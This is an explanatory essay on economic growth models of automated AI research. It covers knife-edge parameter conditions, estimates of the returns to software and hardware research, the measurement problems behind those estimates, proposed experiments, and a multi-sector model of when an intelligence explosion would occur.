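An economist who automates research in a model can easily forget to let the economy build more of the machines that do it. Suppose she raises γ from 0.1 to 1 and leaves K at its present level. Technology jumps ahead, then slows down for any β above zero, exactly as it would with a constant number of human researchers. This slowdown doesn't show that automated research cannot sustain growth, because it comes from holding K fixed, which removes the main difference between machines and people.

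Ord explicitly holds machines fixed in his model of software research, assuming that computing power grows much more slowly than software efficiency. This simplification is reasonable if the loop finishes in a year and a half, which leaves little time to build chip factories, but the assumption fails over several decades.

The two loops can also work together, and then the mistake is larger. Suppose machines do all the research, λ is one, and better technology makes each machine a better researcher as well as raising output. With a fixed stock of machines, there is a singularity only if β is below one. If output also buys more machines and labour's share of production is 0.6, the limit becomes

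1 + 1/0.6 = 2.67

With a β of 2, growth fades in the first model and reaches a singularity in the second. With a β of 3.1, growth still fades at today's labour share, but machines would have to do only 52 per cent of production to prevent this, compared with 68 per cent in the table. All these figures are for a single-sector economy with one β, but ideas may be much easier to find in software than elsewhere.

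## Checking whether the result depends on one exact parameter value

With fully automated research on a fixed stock of computers, growth is steady only if λ exactly equals β. Economists build growth models to reproduce America's record of steady growth, and if ideas in the model build on earlier ideas, they have to give some quantity an exact value to do so. A result that relies on such a knife-edge condition can change completely when the value moves slightly, so it helps to know which of a model's assumptions must hold exactly.

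### Romer's exact proportionality

The standard example is the model in Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*. Firms do research because they can patent a new design and charge more than it costs to make the product. The patent stops rivals from making the same widget, but it doesn't stop other inventors from reading the patent and learning from it. Each design therefore adds to a stock of knowledge that every researcher can use for free. In the notation used here,

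rate of change of A = c × E × A

which means that λ is one and β is zero. A is the number of designs, and E is the skill and training of everyone in research.

Romer compares an engineer working today with an equally educated one from a hundred years ago. Today's engineer is more productive because she can use a century of solved problems. That is hard to dispute, but the equation also requires that if the stock of knowledge has grown tenfold, she produces exactly ten times as many designs as the earlier engineer.

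Dividing by A leaves a growth rate of c × E, so a constant number of researchers gives constant growth forever. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If knowledge helped research less than proportionally, while manufacturing wages kept rising in line with A, skilled people would leave research and growth would slow. He kept exact proportionality because it simplified the algebra and because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. He also thought that assumptions about very high levels of A hardly affected his question of what makes growth faster or slower. This last reason doesn't apply to singularities, which depend entirely on what happens at very high levels of A.

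Suppose research effort is constant, growth starts at 2 per cent a year, and the exponent on A (1 − β) differs from one. The table shows the growth rate at later dates.

| Exponent on A | Year 50 | Year 90 | Year 500 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% | fades to zero |
| 0.95 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.3% | fades to zero |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | steady |
| 1.05 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 4% | infinite at year 1,000 |
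| 1.5 | 4% | 20% | none | infinite at year 100 |

Only an exponent of exactly one gives steady growth. An exponent of 1.05 meets the condition for a finite-time singularity, but growth barely changes in the first century, taking ninety years to rise from 2 to 2.2 per cent a year. Jones reports in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that American growth averaged 2.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973 and 1.8 per cent from 1973 to 1995. Changes that large would easily hide such a slow rise.

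### Research grew and growth did not

If the growth rate is c × E, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. This prediction, which economists call a scale effect, can be checked against history. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) imagines an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 per cent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 per cent a year before 1929 and 1.75 per cent afterwards.

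Meanwhile, the number of American scientists and engineers in research has grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. Population growth explains only part of this, since Jones (2002) finds that the share of American workers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993. If growth were exactly proportional to the number of researchers, a fivefold increase should have raised it from 2 per cent to 10.

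Something else could have held growth down by just the right amount. Jones finds this implausible because schooling, investment and openness to trade mostly changed in ways that should also have raised growth. Whatever held growth down would have had to cancel those changes too.

The growth figures are much too imprecise to show that an exponent is exactly one. Jones estimates that growth was 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–1987 than in 1880–1929, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher. This interval rules out an increase of eight points, so the case against the scale effect is strong. But with constant research effort and growth of about 2 per cent in the earlier period, an exponent of 1.3 would have raised growth by only about 1.3 points by the later period, which is inside the interval.

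In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) then modified Romer's model to fit this evidence by letting β be above zero, which gave the semi-endogenous model.

### Moving the exact assumption somewhere else

The semi-endogenous model works for any β above zero, but it needs research effort to grow at a constant percentage rate for ever, so population must grow exactly exponentially. The model therefore still depends on an exponent of exactly one, but in the equation for population growth rather than the equation for ideas.

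*Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) discusses this problem, which economists call the linearity critique. Whether the quantity that drives growth is knowledge, machines, education or population, its rate of change has to be exactly proportional to its level, and there is usually no reason why it should be. Jones thought the assumption was most plausible for population, because people "reproduce in proportion to their number". Robert Solow, who developed the standard model of growth through capital, disagreed. *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (Growiec, 2010) reports Solow's objection that birth rates probably depend on the size of the population, and that having children is a social matter in rich countries.

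By the same arithmetic, if population starts out growing at 1 per cent a year and the exponent is 0.95, its growth rate halves after 2,000 years. If the exponent is 1.05, population reaches infinity after 2,000 years. Such small departures from an exponent of 1 would take a very long time to matter, but actual population growth has already departed from a constant rate by much more than they would predict.

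Another group of economists keeps exact proportionality in research and explains the missing scale effect differently. As the economy grows, it makes more kinds of products and researchers spread out across them, so research effort per product stays roughly constant. Growiec cites work by Ha and Howitt and by Madsen that favours this explanation. This explanation also requires an exact assumption, that the number of products grows in proportion to the number of researchers.

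Aghion and colleagues show that automation can produce steady growth with no other technological progress, but only under an exact condition: the economy must automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year.

Growiec proved that if a model must exactly follow a sufficiently smooth growth pattern chosen in advance, it must contain a knife-edge condition. A path that follows the pattern and solves the model's equations no longer solves them if a constant, however small, is added to one of them. The result applies to the S-shaped logistic curve and double exponential growth as well as to exponential growth, so a more flexible pattern doesn't remove the problem.

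A related theorem says what can go wrong. Any model with unbounded growth, but no singularity, has close neighbours that behave quite differently. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows by 2 per cent a year, and add a tiny term in A squared:

rate of change of A = 0.02 × A + 0.000001 × A²

For 200 years, A stays within 0.3 per cent of the exponential path. It reaches infinity in year 495. If the extra term is negative instead, A also stays within 0.3 per cent for 200 years, but it eventually levels off at 20,000. (In models that advance in fixed steps of time, only the levelling off is possible.)

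Growiec leaves open what economists should conclude. They could disregard the infinitely long run and use growth models only over limited periods, accept knife-edge conditions as a normal part of modelling, or build models from data on individual people and firms instead of fitting them to data on the whole economy. He adds that nobody knows whether the instability would show up in 5 years or in 555.

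Limiting the period helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. If the extra term above contains A to the tenth power instead of A squared, the singularity comes in year 55. But nobody has a reason to believe in a tenth-power term. The theorem shows that a disruptive change to the equations always exists, but it doesn't show that such a change is likely.

Steady GDP growth also doesn't prove that anything behind it grows exactly exponentially. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, argues that measured GDP can grow at a stable rate without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods. His explanation is based on how the prices and quantities of individual goods change after they come on the market, and it needs much weaker conditions than the usual models do.

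### What this does to claims about AI

The linearity critique weakens explosions obtained by replacing the researchers in Romer's equation with machines. With E = C × A, the rate of change of A becomes proportional to A squared, and growth that starts at 2 per cent a year reaches infinity in 50 years. But this explosion doesn't depend on β being exactly zero. It takes 56 years if β is 0.1 and 100 years if β is 0.5. The explosion disappears only when β reaches one.

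The critique removes the reason for starting with β at zero. That value was attractive because it gave steady growth with a constant number of researchers, and Jones showed that this number had not been constant. Anyone who predicts an explosion from this model therefore needs separate evidence that β is below λ.

The Type I explosion is more fragile, because it occurs only if machines do every production task. If technology grows by 2 per cent a year and machines do 99 per cent of production, output growth approaches a ceiling of 200 per cent a year (2 per cent divided by labour's 1 per cent share) instead of rising without limit.

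Some exact values can be justified, though. A firm can copy a whole factory, which is a good reason to expect output to be exactly proportional to machines and labour together. Full automation is also an exact value, but it describes a distinct state of the world, in which machines do everything. There is no similar argument that a researcher's productivity should be exactly proportional to the stock of past ideas.

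The critique also counts against people who expect no explosion. While humans do the research, steady growth is possible with any positive β if population grows steadily. Once machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, steady growth requires r to equal exactly 1. A forecast that automated research will continue at the same exponential pace forever therefore depends on one exact parameter value, just as Romer's claim does.

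This changes if computing power grows from outside the loop. If r is below 1 and computing power grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at r/(1 − r) times that rate. With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, computing power that grows by 4 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 9.3 per cent a year. But the result still depends on an exact assumption, which is now that computing power grows at a constant rate.

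Ord questions how much can be concluded from calling a condition a "knife-edge". An exponent of exactly one does look vanishingly unlikely if the rate of change of A is a power of A and the exponent could be anything, but he replies that this conclusion depends mostly on the assumed form of the equation. Someone who is unsure about the form, and gives some probability to A × log(A), should also give some probability to growth that accelerates for ever without a singularity. Growiec's theorem that double exponential growth also needs an exact equation doesn't refute this, because a knife-edge condition can still have a positive probability if there is a reason to expect it.

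Ord also says that small changes to the equation usually don't change the kind of growth. The apparent conflict with Growiec comes from what counts as small. Ord means constants and fluctuations that stay small as the technology level, A, rises. Changing an exponent from 1 to 1.05 multiplies the rate of change by A^0.05, a factor that is only about 1.4 when A is a thousand times its starting level but grows without limit as A rises.

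### A check to run on any model

The researcher first lists every exponent in the model, including any implied by phrases such as "population grows at a constant rate". They then raise and lower each one by a small amount, such as 0.05, while keeping the others fixed, and check whether growth switches between steady, fading and explosive.

| Model | What to change | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
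|---|---|---|---|
| Romer, constant researchers | exponent on A, from 1 | fades | explodes |
| Jones, growing population | exponent on A, from 0.5 | steady but slower | steady but faster |
| Jones, growing population | exponent in the population equation, from 1 | fades | explodes |
| Automated research, λ = β = 1 | λ | fades | explodes |
| Automated research, λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ | explodes later | explodes sooner |

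If a small change in the parameter changes the kind of growth, the result needs a specific reason for the exact value, because no data set can distinguish 1 from a number close enough to it. If the kind of growth stays the same, the next step is to repeat the test with changes as large as the uncertainty in the evidence. The kind of growth in the last row stays the same after a change of 0.05, but not if λ falls to 1.

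Larger changes can also produce other kinds of growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* finds steady growth over a wide range of exponents in a semi-endogenous model with discrete time steps and knowledge that becomes obsolete. But if past discoveries make new ones hard enough to find, the economy can alternate between bursts and slumps of innovation. When knowledge is above its usual path, new ideas are too scarce to replace what becomes obsolete. Knowledge then falls, which makes discoveries easier, and knowledge rises above its path again. The paper describes the parameter values behind its more complicated cycles as a theoretical stress test, not an estimate.

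It also helps to work out when the difference would become visible. If automated research has λ = 1, β = 1.01 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the growth rate gradually falls. With β = 0.96 instead, the model reaches a singularity after 13½ years. But after one year the doubling times are 4.6 and 4.2 months respectively, so a forecast for the next twelve months hardly depends on which value is right.

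## Estimating how fast ideas get harder to find

A year of watching an automated research programme would barely distinguish an r just above one from an r just below it. Economists therefore turn to longer records of human research, and compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Rearranging the formula for balanced growth gives

r = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

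Computer chips, for example, have improved by about 37 per cent a year while research effort on them has grown by about 7.4 per cent a year, which makes r about 5. (These are continuous rates, at which 69 per cent a year means doubling every year.) Research effort took a little over nine years to double, and in that time chips doubled five times.

For AI software, the same division gives some estimates above one and some below, depending on what the researcher counts as progress and as effort.

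### Why steady growth reveals only the ratio

The idea production function has two exponents, and the division gives only λ/β. Taking logarithms shows why:

log(growth rate of A) = constant + λ × log(E) − β × log(A)

When growth is steady, log(E) and log(A) both rise linearly over time and the left side of the equation stays constant. Doubling both exponents then gives an equation that fits equally well. For example, λ = 1 and β = 0.2 fit the chip record as well as λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 do.

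Estimating λ and β separately requires an abrupt change in research effort. If chip companies doubled their research staff overnight, progress would jump from 37 to 74 per cent a year with λ = 1, but only to 52 per cent with λ = 0.5. It would then fall back towards 37 per cent, and the speed of the fall would reveal β. Real research budgets seldom jump like that. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies did rise sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but for most kinds of software the only figure available is an average growth rate over several years, which can't show a jump.

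This explains why GovAI uses a λ as high as 1.40 with a β of 1.01. Both numbers are based on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who themselves call a λ above one unrealistic. They say that the data cannot determine each exponent separately, but they hope that the ratio is still sound. Calculations of how soon a singularity would arrive depend on λ − β, so they have much weaker support than calculations of whether one would arrive at all.

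Even the ratio depends on a choice of units, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the level of technology has no natural unit. An engineer can describe a chip by the number of transistors per square millimetre or by the width of one transistor. Halving the width quadruples the density, so if density improves by 37 per cent a year, width improves by only 18.5 per cent, and r drops from 5 to 2.5. For the software loop, the right unit is the one in which doubling A doubles the effective research workforce, and the available measures only approximate it.

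### Research productivity from cornfields to chips

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) produced the best-known estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They set λ to one and define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. In Romer's model this ratio is constant. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so a laboratory that spends more on equipment counts as having more researchers.

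The rival explanation for the missing scale effect is that researchers spread out over more products while research productivity stays constant for each one. Testing this requires evidence on individual products, so the paper tracks specific measures over decades, including the number of transistors on a chip, the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, the number of new drugs, and deaths from cancer and heart disease. Research productivity fell in nearly every case, which is hard to reconcile with the rival explanation.

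For the whole American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 per cent a year. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1 per cent a year, halving about every 13 years. Over the same period, technology improved by about 1.65 per cent a year. Dividing 5.1 by 1.65 gives the β of 3.1 that appears throughout the literature on growth and AI.

The simple ratio would have given a slightly different answer. Dividing 4.3 by 1.65 makes β about 2.6. The difference arises because American growth has not been quite steady: it has slowed while research effort rose, and the slowdown is further evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Away from a balanced path the full relation is

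growth rate of (growth rate of A) = λ × growth rate of E − β × growth rate of A

and with λ = 1 it gives 3.1.

The table shows how much the results differ between fields. The last column gives the research needed for the next doubling of the technology as a multiple of the research needed for the previous doubling. This multiple is 2^β when λ is one.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r | Research for the next doubling |
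|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times |
| Agriculture | 3.7–5.5% | 2.2–3.3 | 0.30–0.45 | 5–10 times |
| Whole economy | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 | 9 times |
| Corn | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 | 23–147 times |

Chips are at the top of the table although their research productivity fell faster than the economy's. Bloom and colleagues calculate that doubling the density of a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, which sounds like a field that is running dry. But density had doubled about 21 times by then. β measures how much harder research gets with each improvement, not with each year, and chips went through an enormous number of improvements in those years. (Their figures are 35 per cent for annual progress and 6.8 per cent for growth in effort, which again makes r about 5.)

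The two values of β for corn differ only in which research counts as relevant. Counting only work on better seeds gives 7.2. Adding research on crop protection makes research effort grow more slowly and lowers β to 4.5. Deciding what to count is harder in software, where the boundaries of a field are less clear.

Because β ranges from 0.2 to 7.2, we can learn almost nothing about any one field from the average for the whole economy. That average is the right number for a loop that runs through the whole economy, but a poor guide to AI research. Chips are closer in subject, and other estimates for hardware are similarly high. Forethought reports that earlier work by Tom Davidson found an r of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that both may be somewhat too high. But people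 improve chips by building factories and running physical experiments, so estimates for software have to come from software itself.

### Estimates for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the idea production function to several kinds of program. Forethought puts the central values of r at 0.8 for chess engines, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Progress in reinforcement learning means needing less experience to reach a given score, while in computer vision it means needing less computing power to train a system to a given accuracy. The computer vision estimate uses the number of researchers in the field as the input and has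 a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4.

Chess has the best data because engines play rated games, which provide a series of measurements over time instead of one average trend. The estimate of 0.83 has a standard error of only 0.15. But Forethought gives chess less weight than vision because it is further from the kind of AI that might automate research. Both judgements seem right, so the most reliable estimate is for one of the less relevant fields.

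Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort, because more productive researchers publish more, and combined these counts with existing estimates of how fast training efficiency had improved. Each field offers only an average rate of progress, so they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a broad range of possible values and narrows it as far as the data allow. They estimated r at 1.89 for language models (90 per cent range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for vision (0.73 to 2.09). GovAI's statement that r lies between 1.2 and 1.9 is based on these results, so it is not independent evidence.

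Forethought also made a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014 the number of American programming jobs grew about 12-fold and the number of computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, which comes to roughly 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Forethought gives this result little weight, and most programmers are not looking for faster algorithms.

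Its overall best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. The upper part of that range comes from two adjustments, each of which could double r. One is for improvements made after training, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and software that lets a model use tools. The other is for new capabilities, which efficiency figures largely miss. Both omissions are real, but to double r, such gains would have to keep coming as fast as the gains in training efficiency do. A one-time fivefold gain in usefulness raises the level of A but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

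The newest estimate, from October 2026, is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Unlike most earlier work, this paper tries to measure how efficiently developers can run models rather than train them. Its main data series is the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The series is derived from the prices of open-weight models, adjusted for better hardware. Efficiency on this measure grew at a continuous rate of 1.17 a year, or by a factor of 3.2 each year. Because that figure is based on only a few models over a short period, the paper pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, which gives a rate of 0.92. Dividing this by the growth rate of staff at AI companies, about 0.86 a year, gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

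| Software | Central r | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software generally | no single value | 1–4 | Forethought |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |

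Most of the central values are above one, but the estimates aren't independent. They share methods and data on progress, and several of the same people worked on them. Only one of the statistical ranges in the table excludes a value of one, and that estimate depends on using papers to measure research effort.

### What counts as progress

The numerator is the hardest part to estimate. Forethought lists doubling times for AI software efficiency that range from 25 days for a program that plays the video game Dota to 16 months for training image recognition. The figures vary widely even among language models. The table below divides several of these figures by the same growth in research effort, 0.86 a year.

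| Measure of progress in language models | Growth rate | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, slow end of the range (doubles in 14 months) | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Pooled estimate | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training efficiency, central estimate (8 months) | 1.04 | 1.21 |
| Computing power to reach a fixed science score | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training efficiency, fast end of the range (5 months) | 1.66 | 1.93 |
| Price of running a model of fixed ability (3.6 months) | 2.31 | 2.69 |

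The last row is too high as a measure of software progress, since prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. The training figures cover 2012 to 2023, but the staff figures cover the years after ChatGPT, when companies were hiring much faster than before. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the correct r is higher than the table shows.

Combining rates from different years is valid only if progress was steady throughout, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that it was. They suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have accelerated progress. Unsteady progress distorts the estimate less in AI than in the wider economy because growth adjusts faster. After a lasting change in the growth of research effort, technology's growth rate approaches its new level at a speed of β times that level. With β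 at 1 and progress at 0.92 a year, half the gap closes in about nine months, compared with the 14 years that Jones calculated for the wider economy with a β of 3.

The estimate of r also depends on whether growth percentages are yearly increases or continuous rates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI companies' headcount grows by roughly 140 per cent a year. Dividing software progress of 110 per cent a year by this figure gives an r of about 0.8, below the threshold for explosive growth. But a yearly increase of 140 per cent means that headcount multiplies by 2.4, a continuous rate of 0.88. If 110 per cent is also a yearly increase, software improves by a factor of 2.1, a continuous rate of 0.74, and r is 0.85. If 110 per cent is already a continuous rate, like the 1.1 that Ho and Whitfill use for language models, software improves threefold each year and r is 1.26. The two conventions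 agree almost exactly at growth rates of 2 per cent, but at the rates seen in AI, mixing them up can make a fading process look explosive.

### What counts as effort

Measuring research effort by headcount leaves out computers. AI researchers spend much of their time designing experiments that run on large numbers of processors, and companies have been buying processors even faster than they have been hiring. If the extra experiments produced part of the progress, dividing progress by headcount overstates how much the researchers contributed.

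Ho and Whitfill show the effect with figures for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew at 0.85 a year, spending on computing at 1.3, and software efficiency at 1.1. With staff as the only input, r is 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. To include computing they weight each input by its share of research spending, which is the right weight if companies buy inputs in competitive markets and get good value from each. OpenAI's 2024 budget had 700 million dollars for salaries and a billion for research computing, a computing share of 59 per cent. A broader calculation that includes shares given to staff puts it nearer 75 per cent. At 67 per cent, total effort grows at

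0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

and r falls to 0.96. Anywhere between 59 and 75 per cent, it stays between 0.93 and 0.99. The same company over the same three years is therefore above the threshold on one count of its inputs and just below it on the other.

Bloom and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by counting all research spending. Their method would still need care in AI, because the price of computation has been falling while wages have not. Counting calculations instead of spending on computers would make measured research input grow faster and lower the estimate of r further. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* treats research effort as a combination of computing power and thinking, and what r means when the stock of computers is fixed depends on how easily one can replace the other.

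Ideas from outside a company bias the estimate in the opposite direction. OpenAI's researchers read academic papers, and language models use methods from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, uses "residual connections", which pass information around a layer of the network as well as through it. These connections draw heavily on work in computer vision, which counts of language papers or of OpenAI's staff leave out.

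Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in companies, so including it would lower the growth of total effort and raise r. Suppose half of the useful ideas came from outside the big companies and effort there grew at 0.2 a year. The average growth of effort in the OpenAI example would drop from 1.15 to 0.68, and r would rise from 0.96 to 1.6. The half is only an illustration, and a smaller share may be better. Ho and Whitfill mention that outside ideas may be less useful because nobody has tried them on the largest models. Still, this correction could easily be larger than the one for computing.

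A company that doubles its staff in a year may have to hire less experienced people, or it may hire mostly for sales. In both cases, effective research labour grows by less than headcount, so the true r is higher than an estimate based on headcount. Publication counts have the opposite weakness if researchers divide the same work into more papers, or if companies stop publishing.

The sizes of these errors are unknown, and they do not all bias the estimates in the same direction. This is a good reason to distrust the narrower ranges in the table of estimates, which reflect uncertainty about the values of the inputs but not about whether they were the right inputs to use.

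### Whether human values apply to AI researchers

Every estimate so far describes research done by people. To use one for an automated workforce, we have to assume that λ and β stay the same when machines do the research.

Keeping the same β for AI systems is fairly reasonable, since how quickly a field runs out of easy ideas should depend more on the field than on who is doing the research. λ is less certain. Copies of one AI system could immediately share everything they learn, which would reduce duplicated work, but they could also all have the same ideas, which would increase it. Since r is proportional to λ, a small difference would matter. If λ were a fifth lower for AI systems than for people, an r of 1.07 would become 0.86. Limits on how much research can be done in parallel could lower r further.

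Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* lists several advantages that automated researchers may have and that a headcount would miss. Each copy could improve its judgement about which research to pursue much faster than a person can. AI systems will also presumably not be tempted to leave and found a competitor, which some growth models imply would help technology a great deal. Judgement that keeps improving strengthens the feedback, because it makes the effective workforce grow faster than the number of copies. Loyalty to one employer would instead raise the constant c once, speeding up research by some factor without changing whether progress accelerates from there.

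Past researchers also benefited from growing computing power, which let them try methods that had been pointless on smaller machines. Each new scale may therefore have brought new easy ideas. A software loop running on a fixed stock of computers would not get these, so β could be higher than the record suggests. To allow for fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its best guess for the returns to software research from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. Forethought chose the new range by judgement rather than calculating it, and the threshold of 1 now falls well inside the range instead of at the very bottom.

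The date of automation also matters. If r declines as software approaches its physical limits, its average over the past decade overstates its value at any later date. Forethought infers that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes early, when more improvements are still possible.

### Why counts of AI activity do not measure r

AI companies now publish figures on how much their own systems work. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 report that, by mid-August, its coding agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. This would amount to a quadrupled workforce only if an agent-workday contributed as much research as a human workday.

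But running time doesn't measure research labour, since an agent that spends six hours on a wrong approach adds to the count and contributes nothing. The agents add 31 per cent to the workforce if a day of an agent's work is equivalent to a tenth of a person's day, and 310 per cent if it is equivalent to a full day. OpenAI also reports that its computing power increased over the period, and that people still direct the work and sometimes delay it.

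Even a perfect measure of the agents' labour in one month would not be enough to estimate r, because r compares two growth rates. To estimate it from OpenAI's agents, one would have to know how quickly their effective labour grew over several years and how quickly software improved as a result. The share of research tasks that AI completes with little supervision, which Anthropic reports, has the same limitation. Such figures show that automation is advancing, but they do not measure how much each round of work improves the next, and whether the automated process would speed itself up depends on that.

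### Measurements and experiments that would

A better estimate of the rate of software progress would be the most useful single measurement. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, learning this rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether software research explodes, compared with 11 per cent for learning the growth of research effort. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten. A company could improve on them without any new theory by recording every few months how much computing power its best system needs to complete a fixed set of research tasks.

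To measure research inputs, GovAI wants companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, computers that run experiments, and computers that run AI systems that do research. Outsiders have to guess the split from incomplete budget data, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI. Governments could require the figures, which the companies already have.

Better records would still give only the ratio, and would still mix the effects of people and computers, because companies expand both at once. Experiments can vary one at a time, so Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly sized computing budgets and comparing how much the software improves under each budget. They would also test whether methods discovered in small training runs work in large ones. If those methods do work at scale, a shortage of computers for experiments would hold research back less. They also propose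 finding out how much past progress came from better training data. If most of it did, they would think an explosion less likely, though they add that AI systems might be able to produce better data themselves.

With AI agents, a laboratory could measure the exponents directly, which was never practical with people. To estimate λ, it could give the same problem to 100 agents and to 400 agents for the same length of time. If the larger group improves the software twice as much, λ is one half. The laboratory would have to run the test both with computing power for experiments increased in proportion to the number of agents and with it held fixed, because the first version measures the effect of adding agents and computers together, and the second measures the effect of adding agents alone.

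β needs a comparison across levels of technology. The laboratory could ask one group of agents to improve training software from several different years, with equal effort each time. Suppose they make the oldest version 20 per cent more efficient, and make a version that was already eight times as good only 10 per cent more efficient. Research productivity has then halved over three doublings, so β is one third. There is an obvious difficulty: agents that have read about the later discoveries will find the old software very easy to improve, which would exaggerate β. The test would need agents whose training data stopped before those discoveries, or software whose history nobody has published.

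Experiments like these are affordable on small AI models. The most important question is whether the results hold for the largest ones, but answering it takes a full-scale training run, which only a handful of companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill also accept that an experiment would still mislead if its results were interpreted with the wrong model.

One could instead wait until machines do the research and see whether progress speeds up. Li and colleagues calculated how long that would take in a favourable case, where an observer sees every improvement as it arrives and already knows the starting rate and how much faster improvements would come if research were explosive. By their formula, if λ − β is 0.39 and each improvement is 10 per cent, the observer needs about 29 improvements to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. If software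 initially doubles every 4.5 months, those improvements take about 11 months on the accelerating path, and the singularity is expected in month 17. Real observers would need longer because they would see only papers, product releases and unfinished experiments.

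## Combining software, hardware and the rest of the economy

The returns to research are about 5 for computer chips but about 0.3 for the whole economy, and a model with a single β can't represent both. Davidson and colleagues therefore give each kind of technology its own returns to research and let progress in one field help the others. Their model has three research sectors, for AI software, computing hardware and general technology, and a fourth sector that produces goods and services.

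The idea of including hardware is older. According to Ord, the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff (in 1985) and Hans Moravec (in 1999) modelled AI labour that speeds up chip improvement.

### Two fields that help each other

Let S be software efficiency and H the amount of computing that a dollar's worth of chips provides. Suppose each field gets harder as it advances, but benefits from progress in the other:

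growth rate of S = c × H^p × S^(−β₁)

growth rate of H = d × S^q × H^(−β₂)

The exponents p and q measure the spillovers. If hardware stayed constant, software growth would fade for any positive β₁, and hardware growth would likewise fade if software stayed constant.

Now make hardware 1 per cent better. Software research speeds up, but it also uses up easy ideas, and by the time software is p/β₁ per cent better its growth rate is back where it started. Each 1 per cent of better software in turn makes hardware q/β₂ per cent better. The original 1 per cent therefore comes back as

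(p × q) / (β₁ × β₂) per cent

Growth is explosive if p × q is greater than β₁ × β₂, meaning that the spillovers outweigh the diminishing returns. For example, suppose both βs are 0.5, p is 0.4 and q is 0.9. A 1 per cent improvement in hardware leads to a 0.8 per cent improvement in software, which leads to a further 1.44 per cent improvement in hardware. Growth is therefore explosive, although it would fade in either field alone. If q is only 0.4, the further improvement in hardware is 0.64 per cent and growth fades.

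### The test for any number of sectors

With more sectors, an improvement can travel by many routes, and some of them pass through the same sector several times. The general test starts from a table of all the direct effects, which mathematicians call a matrix. Here is the table for the explosive example:

| | Software 1% better | Hardware 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress in software rises by | 0.5% | 0.4% |
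| Yearly progress in hardware rises by | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The effect of each field on itself is 1 − β, and the effects of the two fields on each other are p and q. Growth speeds up only if yearly progress, the absolute amount added to S or H in a year, rises by a larger percentage than the technology itself.

Suppose software gets 2 per cent better and hardware 3 per cent better. Yearly progress then rises by 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3, or 2.2 per cent, in software and by 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 3, or 3.3 per cent, in hardware. Each rise is 1.1 times the improvement in that field. When some mix of improvements gives the same factor for every field, that factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix. Davidson and colleagues show that growth is explosive if the largest eigenvalue is above one.

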